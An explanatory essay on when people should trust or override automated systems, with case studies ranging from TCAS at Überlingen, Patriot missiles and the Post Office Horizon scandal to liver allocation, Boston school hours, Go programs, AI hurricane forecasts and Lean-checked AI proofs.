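A navigation app can spread traffic between roads, as in Pigou's example, without holding anyone at a red light. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes Google's test of this in ten American cities. Google chose about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and changed Google Maps to steer drivers away from them if another route took a similar time. For six months it alternated daily between the changed and normal versions. The change affected fewer than 2% of trips.

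Google switched the whole city at once so that it could measure the benefit to all drivers. If it had diverted a random half of the drivers each day, the other half would also have benefited from the emptier roads. Comparing the two groups would have missed much of the benefit and might have made the diversion look harmful.

Speeds rose by about 2% on the congested stretches and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the extra traffic. At rush hour, the overall rise was 0.5%. SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), reports that travel times fell by 0.7%, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip.

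The environmental benefit is less clear. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, whereas SFGate reports a total of about 1,000 tons a year.

Arora and Kreidieh do not give a separate result for the drivers whom Google diverted. Their loss was probably small, since the app offered them only routes with similar travel times. But traffic can speed up on every road while drivers who take a longer route arrive later, so faster roads don't prove that the diverted drivers saved time. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the cities about the experiment.

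Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers, told SFGate that a larger improvement could attract more drivers until the roads were as slow as before. A trial that changes the routes every other day would be unlikely to reveal this, because people don't start commuting by car after one day of faster traffic.

### When a switch-off is fair

Turning a system off shows what happens without it, which its own records can't. It also captures people's reactions, which researchers have to assume in a simulation. When Minnesota turned off its ramp meters, for example, some drivers left home earlier. Others probably moved to local streets that the consultants weren't monitoring, so the consultants may not have measured the whole effect.

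Google's test switched back and forth many times, so the changed and normal days had similar weather and seasons. This avoids one weakness of the Minnesota test. Neither test lasted long enough to show what would happen if people had years to adapt, for example by moving house. Minnesotans who knew that the meters might return in December had little reason to move.

Switching a system off can also hurt people. During the weeks when Minnesota's meters were off, there were about 99 more rush-hour crashes than the consultants would have expected. The test was defensible because people seriously disagreed about whether the meters did any good, and the state could have turned them back on at any time. Repeating it would be harder to justify now that the likely increase in crashes is known.

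The case against switching a system off is stronger when the harm is irreversible. If a health service alternated each month between its system for allocating livers and an older one, some patients would die who would have received a liver in a different month. That might still be acceptable if doctors had no idea which system was better, since the service has to use one of them, but it would be wrong once there was good evidence that one prevented more deaths. Researchers could instead apply a different rule to past cases, but they would have to estimate how long patients would have lived with livers they never received.

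### How the UK chooses who gets a liver

The UK changed its rules for sharing out donated livers in March 2018. Until then, a liver went first to the transplant centre for the area, which usually chose the patient in greatest need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, explains on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page that its new scheme matches livers to patients nationally and aims to help those who will benefit most. It expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

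When a liver becomes available, a computer uses facts about each patient to estimate, for most of them, how much of the next five years they would live without a transplant. It then uses facts about both patient and donor to estimate how much of the five years after a transplant they would live with this liver. The Transplant Benefit Score is the second estimate minus the first. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if their surgeons decline it, the liver goes to someone else.

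Offering a liver to the patient who would gain the most years from it can put a less sick patient first. Suppose one patient would live six months without the liver and two and a half years with it, while another would live eighteen months without it and four and a half years with it. The first is in more immediate danger, but the second would get the offer because they would gain three years rather than two.

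The scheme covers only livers from donors who died after losing all brain function. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to a particular centre, which chooses the patient.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated the scheme's first two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Deaths on the waiting list fell, and survival after transplants did not get worse. This is encouraging, but it comes from comparing the periods before and after the change. The UK began sharing livers nationally at the same time as it introduced the score, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the score. The evaluation was also not fully independent, since NHS Blood and Transplant's presentation *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* acknowledges the work of two of the evaluators, Rhiannon Taylor and Dave Collett.

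### Whether the score is unfair to younger patients

Critics object that the scheme disadvantages younger patients because it counts only the next five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 60-year-old would live for 2 without one and 4.4 with one. The older patient comes first because they gain 2.4 years by this measure and the younger patient gains 1.3. But over their whole lives, the younger patient might gain 30 years and the older one 15.

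The five-year limit matters most if transplants usually succeed. Almost everyone's estimated survival with a transplant is then close to five years, so the ranking depends mainly on how long patients would live without one. Younger people tend to survive longer with a failing liver, which lowers their scores.

After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients. Death rates became more equal across age groups, and fewer people died after a short time on the waiting list. Supporters can therefore argue that the shift corrected a disadvantage to older patients, who had been more likely to die.

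The transplant service's main reply to criticism is that the scheme has met its objectives. According to Allen and colleagues, the service also continues to monitor the score and investigate signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage. There are also practical reasons to look only five years ahead. Predictions over 30 years would be much less reliable, and would rest partly on data from patients who had their transplants when treatment was worse. A younger patient who can safely wait may also get the next liver, in which case both that patient and the recipient of the first liver live.

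But this last argument fails if the younger patient is repeatedly passed over for older patients until too ill for surgery. It also leaves out years of illness on the waiting list, which a score based on survival doesn't count. A fall in deaths on the list doesn't resolve the objection, because the critics want the scheme to count years of life that it ignores. The service could show how much the limit matters by publishing results for each age group and recalculating past rankings with a ten-year limit.

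The service has since reviewed the scheme. The British Liver Trust, a charity, collected patients' views on whether the scheme should continue in its current form. Several patient groups responded jointly in April 2025, asking for experts to review how the algorithm calculates its scores and for the service to share the calculation openly (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period up to about September 2025, still describes a scheme that offers livers mainly to named patients.

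### Boston's new school hours

Boston Public Schools had already used an algorithm to plan bus routes, with some success, when it tried to change its school hours. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had won the district's competition to plan better routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the district used the team's routes in 2017 and needed 7% fewer buses.

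The same team then helped to plan new start times for the autumn of 2018. The main aim was to let teenagers sleep later, because research suggested that this would help them learn. Officials said that younger children would have to start earlier to keep bus costs down (GBH, *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times*, 2017). The district also hoped to save money to spend on teaching.

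*5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reports that the plan would have changed the hours of 84% of the city's 125 schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) gives the example of the Henderson School, where the day would have begun at 7:15 instead of 8:30.

Schools that start early also finish early, so parents would have had to pay for more after-school care or work fewer hours. One father quoted in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* said that a 2 p.m. finish would make it very hard for his wife to return to work. Hundreds of parents protested at a school committee meeting. The district dropped the plan on 22 December, about two weeks after families learned their new hours.

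### What the protest showed

The consultation was clearly at fault. It reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). But it did not explain how the plan would change students' days, and families had no chance to try out the model. A parent who sincerely supported more sleep for teenagers, and then found that her six-year-old had to be at school by 7:15, had not consented to that timetable.

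There is also some evidence that the objective was wrong. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, admitted in a letter to families that the plan "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". A planner can tell an algorithm to limit how far any school's hours move, or to count the cost of extra childcare, but either change leaves less room to help teenagers or save money on buses. If the district had known the plan's full effect on families beforehand, it might have chosen a different balance.

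Loss aversion probably played a part too, since people often object more strongly to losing something they have than to never having had it. There was no particular reason to think the old hours were fair, and Chang said they contained "institutional inequities". But families who already had inconvenient hours had less reason to protest at meetings than families about to get them. The district's earlier survey had also found parents with opposing preferences in every school, so any timetable would have disappointed many people.

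But a parent who has arranged her job around an 8:30 start will face real difficulties if it moves to 7:15, even if she would have managed well with 7:15 from the beginning. A school district could separate these difficulties from a simple dislike of change by offering families free after-school care and more notice than the nine months or so that Boston gave. If most of the opposition then disappeared, the practical difficulties had probably been the main problem.

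The protest doesn't show whether the timetable would have been better for the city as a whole. Critics quoted by the parents' group QUEST called the decision "not racially equitable" and expected it to harm families of colour, while the district thought it would make school hours fairer. The new hours never took effect, so nobody could measure who benefited.

### Evidence and appeal in the three cases

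The three systems differ in how well anyone could test them and in what people could do if they objected:

| | Comparison without the system | Who may lose | Ways to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp meters | Eight-week shutdown | Drivers on short trips and near city centres | Pressure on the legislature |
| Liver scheme | Results under the earlier rules | Younger patients, according to critics | Doctors' appeals and reviews of the scheme |
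| Boston timetable | None | Families with much earlier hours | Public protest |

The evidence is strongest for the ramp meters, and shutting them down also tested drivers' complaints fairly. Individual appeals would hardly have worked, because everyone in the queue wants to go first. The state instead made exceptions through general rules. Some ramps had a lane where vehicles carrying several people could pass the queue, and the later four-minute limit protected every driver without anyone having to ask.

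Liver patients need individual appeals more, because a mistake can kill them and their doctors may know something that the score leaves out. The UK has a national appeals panel for patients who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the waiting list. Someone already on the list may have a different complaint, such as an out-of-date blood test that lowers their score. They can only raise that complaint if they or their doctors can see what went into the calculation, which is a good reason to grant the charities' request for openness. An objection to the five-year limit concerns everyone on the list, so it belongs in a review of the scheme rather than in one patient's appeal.

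In Boston, families had no obvious way to change their own school's hours except by defeating the whole plan. Exceptions would have been difficult, since changing one school's hours could have disrupted the buses for several others. But the district had a model that could calculate those effects. The district could have used it to show parents at the Henderson School what an 8:30 start would cost and which other schools would have to change their hours.

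## Case reports of disputes between people and machines

Turning off Minnesota's ramp meters showed how they affected thousands of drivers at once. Accident investigators study a single conflict, sometimes second by second, and can explain why someone obeyed or ignored a machine.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen, Germany. All 71 people on the two planes died. Both planes had a working Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The Tupolev's TCAS advised its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller in Zurich told them to descend, and they did.

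The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the cockpit recordings, the radio traffic and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Descent begins; TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend"; the captain complies |
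| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | Crew report their TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend before TCAS gave any advice. The crew had been watching the other aircraft on their display for about a minute and a half and expected to have to avoid it, so the instruction made sense to them. The instructor in command ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. TCAS issued its advice to climb just as the aircraft started to descend.

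The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was advising them to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked whether they should descend. The controller then repeated his instruction because nobody had acknowledged it, and the discussion stopped. He also told them that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet on their right, but it was on their left and had already begun to descend. A crew who believed him would have thought that climbing would take them towards it. The copilot raised the matter again eight seconds before the collision.

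The controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone, at two workstations, while his colleague rested. His managers had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen and the direct telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger rang eleven times without getting through. When he saw the Tupolev start descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to a delayed Airbus on the other screen. He didn't hear the Boeing crew's report. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

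The controller's instruction for the Tupolev to descend came at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft as far apart as the rules required, but it was not foolish. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the collision and would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

### How one crew can defeat both systems

TCAS measures the distance and altitude of other aircraft by exchanging signals with their transponders. It projects each aircraft's path and recalculates the time to their closest approach every second. At that altitude, it issues a warning when less than 48 seconds remain and an advisory when less than 35 remain. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate to advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its crew got the advisory to descend.

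The designers assume that a pilot will begin to respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. In the 36 seconds between the advisories and the collision, that response would have moved each aircraft more than 700 feet. If both crews had complied, the aircraft could have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart. If one had complied and the other had stayed level, they would have been more than 700 feet apart. But if one crew complies and the other moves in the same direction at the same speed, the gap does not grow.

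The Boeing's captain followed his advisory, as he was supposed to, and descended alongside the Tupolev. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, his crew was the only party the investigators didn't criticise. The two advisories met the obedience condition, since each was the best choice for one crew if the other crew followed theirs. By departing from its advisory, the Tupolev's crew gave up its protection and made it dangerous for the Boeing's crew to obey.

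TCAS could in principle have reversed its advice once the Tupolev was clearly descending. The designers had restricted reversals because users would lose trust in a system that often changed its advice. One condition was that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended almost level with each other, so the system kept advising the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. A later version, 7.1, allows a reversal when two aircraft climb or descend together. The accident therefore showed that the system's rules were at fault as well as the crew's decision.

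### Why the rules gave the machine priority

The pilots' instructions were contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described obeying controllers as the most important way to avoid collisions and TCAS as an additional instrument, but another page prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets the rules for air travel, left the pilot free to use his best judgement. One of its technical annexes warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory, but pilots were unlikely to look there.

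According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had been trained in. That is a little generous to the Tupolev's crew, given the prohibition in their manual. But unlike the Boeing's crew, they had never practised responding to an advisory in a simulator.

A similar conflict had almost caused a much larger disaster in Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend but gave the flight number of one of the airline's Boeing 747s. The 747's TCAS advised its crew to climb, but the captain followed the controller and descended. The DC-10's crew also descended, as their TCAS had advised. The 747's captain saw the other aircraft in time and dived beneath it. About 100 people were hurt, but all 677 on the two aircraft survived. Japan's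 investigators published their report less than two weeks after the collision at Überlingen.

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS advisories whatever a controller told them, unless complying was too dangerous. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly the next year. The investigators argued that an advisory appears only after the controller has failed to separate the aircraft. By then there is no time to discuss it, and the system works only if crews everywhere comply.

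A consistent rule in the controller's favour could also have prevented the collision at Überlingen, if the Boeing's captain had kept to his assigned altitude. The aircraft collided because the two crews gave priority to different sources. But TCAS has several advantages over a controller in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It recalculates every second, advises both crews at the same moment, and would not have confused two flight numbers as the trainee in Japan did. These advantages do not make TCAS better than controllers at managing traffic in general. The rule to follow TCAS applies only to a narrow group of cases in which the controller's plan has probably gone wrong.

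The rule also has an exception. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, holds that an advisory takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as not hitting the ground.

### How often pilots follow the advice

Rules giving the machine priority did not ensure that pilots complied. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, studied 12 months of Eurocontrol's radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They considered the first advisory each crew received, if it lasted at least eight seconds, and were able to assess 1,032 of these. Based on the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds, they found that pilots had followed 38% correctly and responded too weakly to 24%. In 34% of cases (348 advisories), the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the one advised. FlightGlobal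 reported 33%, using an earlier edition of the study from which the researchers later removed some duplicates.

Most of the crews counted as moving in the opposite direction, a third of the total, did not repeat the Tupolev's mistake. In 315 of the 348 cases, TCAS had advised the pilot to level off. An aircraft climbing fast would count as moving in the opposite direction if it was still climbing eight seconds later, even if the pilot had begun to slow the climb. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised a second method that allows for reaction time and realistic acceleration, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction. By this method, pilots followed 55% of advisories and did the opposite of 1%. They responded too weakly to 31% and showed no detectable response to 9%.

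TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system, typically issues an advisory to level off when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet from another aircraft. Pilots who are slow to follow it often know they are about to level off anyway, whereas TCAS only projects their present path. In a handful of close encounters, aircraft that levelled off late from a climb ended up farther from the other aircraft, on average, than those that followed the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski warn against concluding that ignoring TCAS is safer, because most of these pilots were already about to level off. A pilot who has misheard his assigned altitude would feel just as sure of his plan, and TCAS is meant to catch that mistake.

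Advisories to climb or descend are more worrying. Even by the more lenient method, pilots properly followed only 85 of 270, and 63 produced no detectable response. Pilots complied least when TCAS advised them to start doing something new, which is when their obedience matters most. They followed the advice in 58 of 151 cases when the aircraft was already moving in the advised direction, but in only 2 of 38 when it was flying level. In 24 of those 38, they did not detectably respond. These results are limited by the small number of level aircraft and by radar data that were updated only every four seconds.

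The study did not examine why pilots failed to follow advisories. A common explanation is that they can see the other aircraft and judge that it is no threat. But they also failed to follow many advisories at high altitude, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft in time. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' association has warned that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on their display.

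In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so a crew that ignored it could not come into conflict with another crew following its own advisory. That kind of conflict, which killed the people at Überlingen, could arise only in the other 172 encounters. Pilots usually can't tell which kind of encounter they are in, which is a good reason to have one rule for both.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

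People can also have too little chance to question a machine's decision. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, the system again mistook an aircraft for a missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18, killing the pilot.

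A British military board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed as well. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they couldn't easily find out what other units knew about the aircraft. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

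Describing this simply as automation bias would be unfair to the Patriot crew. Unlike the pilots in Mosier's simulated engine fire, who had other instruments that contradicted the automated checklist, the crew had very little to check the classification on their screen against. The people who deployed the crew without communications and taught them to trust the software had removed most of their opportunity to disagree before the Tornado appeared.

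The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically. This would have suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms in addition to nine correct warnings, so roughly three in ten of its warnings would be false.

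The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which is the opposite of what investigators recommended after Überlingen. In both cases people had less than a minute or so to act, but the consequences of obeying a mistaken machine were very different. A needless climb frightens passengers and may inconvenience a controller, whereas a needless launch kills the crew of a friendly aircraft. Failing to fire at a real missile can also kill people, so a crew can't wait until it is certain, but it had more reason to check in this war because enemy missiles were rare.

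### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office had years to discover that its accounting system, Horizon, was faulty. It introduced the system, built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in thousands of branches from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches and had to cover any losses for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed shortfalls that many of them could not explain, the Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters and others in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

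A sub-postmaster knew whether she had taken the money, but she could not prove her innocence, because a thief would also have denied the theft. She could see the figures on her screen but not most of the records needed to trace an error. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his unexplained losses. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000 and won, and the legal costs bankrupted him.

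The sub-postmasters' denials would have been much more persuasive together. If hundreds of people with no criminal record report the same kind of loss soon after a new system is installed, there is obvious reason to suspect the system. But many sub-postmasters recalled being told that nobody else had this problem. Each complaint then looked like an isolated excuse, and the sub-postmasters had no easy way of finding one another.

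Horizon's reliability on ordinary days did not show that it was right about the losses sub-postmasters disputed. If 10,000 branches balanced their accounts every month and the system wrongly showed a shortfall once in every thousand balances, it would be right 99.9% of the time but still produce 120 false shortfalls a year. If 60 real thefts also caused shortfalls that year, two-thirds of all the shortfalls would be false. The Post Office needed to know how often Horizon was right when a sub-postmaster disputed a loss, and it could have learned this only by investigating those disputes with an open mind.

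English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. This made the computer's records harder to challenge, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office long denied. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office did not pass that advice on to the people convicted in its prosecutions until years later.

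In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its original version was not remotely robust. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds more. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It concluded that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, yet maintained the fiction that its data were always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

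The sub-postmasters had no authority to override the system, so a rule that people must be able to override it would not have been enough. They needed access to the transaction records and someone independent of the Post Office to examine them. The courts' presumption that computers work correctly also needed to change, and the government began reviewing it in January 2025.

### Move 37 and the programs that lose to odd play

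A surprising choice can also be a good one. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program developed by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Some commentators thought AlphaGo made a mistake on the 37th move of the second game. The program had estimated that a human would play that move about one time in 10,000. It won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

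AlphaGo's record was a better reason to take move 37 seriously than the win that followed. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee once, and the position was of a kind it had trained for. The win doesn't prove that the move was the best one available, since a strong player can win after a doubtful move.

Two games later, Lee played a brilliant and unexpected move, the 78th, and AlphaGo's replies again puzzled the commentators. This time the replies were mistakes, and Lee won. Spectators could not have distinguished AlphaGo's good move in the earlier game from these mistakes by how odd the moves looked, or by AlphaGo's overall record, which was excellent on both days.

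Later research found that the mistakes could be systematic. A team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could beat it. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the ring was in danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Developers trained programs to resist such attacks, but in 2024 researchers found new attacks that worked.

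KataGo's record came mostly from games against opponents who were trying to play well, so it is strong evidence about an unexpected move in a normal game but much weaker evidence about one in a position that no sensible player would reach. Lange would call this a domain mismatch. It is hard for a user to notice because the board, the rules and the program are unchanged. A spectator who saw the ring forming would have had good reason to doubt KataGo only if she had heard about the weakness.

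### AI forecasts of hurricanes

In 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using an experimental AI model from Google DeepMind alongside the established models. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. Forecasters can usually check a prediction against the actual weather within a few days.

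In about 40 of the model's 50 simulations that October, Tropical Storm Melissa reached Category 5, the highest on the scale. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, predicted that Melissa would strengthen unusually fast and reach Category 4. He mentioned the simulations in his public discussion but wrote that he was not ready to forecast Category 5 because the storm's track was still uncertain. Melissa reached Category 5 and struck Jamaica at that strength on 28 October.

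The AI model was closer to the truth, but that doesn't mean Papin was wrong to hold back. Forty simulations out of 50 amount to an 80% chance only if the predicted outcome happens about 80% of the time when that many simulations agree, and nobody could know this from the model's first season. Papin also relied on the model in part, using it to make a bold forecast and warning readers of the more extreme possibility without committing the centre to it.

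A whole season of forecasts is better evidence than one storm. In preliminary figures for the Atlantic in 2025, the Google model's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the Global Forecast System, the US government's main global model. A forecaster choosing between the two would have had good reason to prefer the Google model. But only a few storms each season last long enough for many five-day forecasts, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share their errors. The averages also include days when the models agreed. The Hurricane Center could learn more from its records by picking out the forecasts on which the models differed most and counting how often each came closer.

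### Which disputes get a report

Accident reports don't show how often an automated system fails. If investigators act only after a collision, their files will contain only failures, whether the system fails once in a thousand encounters or once in a million. They don't write long reports about flights on which the crew followed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, and landed on time, or ignored a needless advisory and nothing happened. The Hurricane Center, by contrast, checks its forecasts whether they turned out well or badly.

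Fame also affects which cases people hear about, but it favors successes. People remember move 37 because it was strange and AlphaGo won, but far fewer remember the strange moves with which it lost the fourth game. A reader who knew only about Überlingen and move 37 might conclude that people should defer to machines, while one who knew only about Patriot and Horizon might conclude the opposite. More cases of either kind would not show how often people or machines are right.

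An accident investigation can show which data should be collected. At Überlingen, the controller did not know what TCAS had advised because he relied on the pilots to report it by radio. In 2004 the BFU recommended that ICAO start developing a way for aircraft to send their advisories to controllers automatically. Michalski and Drozdowski later used transponder messages of this kind to count the advisories in 1,084 encounters. In one encounter, a pilot did not properly follow the advice to climb, and two aircraft passed within 24 feet of each other vertically.

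## Evidence about AI models whose choices users cannot easily check

A hurricane forecaster learns within days whether a model's prediction was right. Anyone with a computer can check some of AI models' outputs even sooner, without knowing how the model reached them. Most choices that people dispute are harder to judge. When an assistant refuses a request, or a software agent does something its user never asked for, the user has little evidence beyond what the developer has promised and what testers have found.

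### Proofs that a computer can check

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to programs called proof assistants, of which Lean is the most popular. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. Lean then checks whether every step follows from axioms, definitions and previously proved theorems, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

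AI models now write formal proofs faster than people can read them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

A doctor needs to know how often a diagnostic program is right when it contradicts her, but a mathematician who gets a Lean proof from a model doesn't need to know the model's record. Even if the model's first 99 attempts had failed, its hundredth proof would be just as good as any other if it passed Lean's check. The mathematician relies instead on Lean and on whoever has read the statement of the theorem.

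People still have to read a theorem's statement because Lean can't check whether it expresses what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the example is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

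People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the two lines covered only the case n = 4, Lean would accept a correct proof, and nothing in its output would show that most of the theorem was missing.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper with Lean code would be wrong about roughly one in eight of them.

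Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. In one recent AI-written proof of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines. The blog's author had not met anyone who had checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof passes, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

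Someone also has to run the check. The blog author's computer ran out of memory while checking the 13 million lines about Fermat, and the author declined to vouch for them until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. The author also ran the code in isolation, since a program written by an AI could in theory delete the user's files. Lean itself can have faults, and in August 2026 its creator described one in the part that checks proofs. A second, independently written checker would make such a fault much less likely to matter.

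### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof came with Lean code, so a computer could check whether the formal proof was valid. Five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee to examine it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the hard question left for the committee was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

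Douglas and colleagues compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak, because it did not establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Without that work, a claim could have gone slightly beyond the valid proof offered for it, and only specialists could have noticed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction is based, which a proof checker can't detect either.

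The committee kept the proof to itself while it worked, and other researchers objected. Anyone can run the check, but only if they have the files. Douglas and colleagues still think a short delay is valuable, because the proof can then appear with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they also think the physics community should set the policy, and on 25 November they released all their remaining material, marked as unassessed.

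### Where the curve seeds came from

A surprising claim about history can be just as easy to check. Much of the internet's security depends on a set of elliptic curves that the US standards agency, NIST, published in 2000. Each curve comes from a 20-byte seed, which a public procedure scrambles to produce one of the numbers defining the curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness nobody else knew about.

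In the usual, more innocent story, Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, had scrambled a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the wording. Amateur investigators tried to find the sentence, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda organised a reward for the answer. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude answered that there was no sentence, which few people had expected, and that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

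Anyone can check Claude's claim independently. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports writing a separate program to verify it. If you start the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and take its output 20 bytes at a time, the 1,842nd string is the published seed of the P-256 curve. Other starting times give the seeds of the other curves.

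Coincidence can't explain the match. Even if someone tried 10,000 strings for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, the chance of matching a particular 20-byte seed by accident would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

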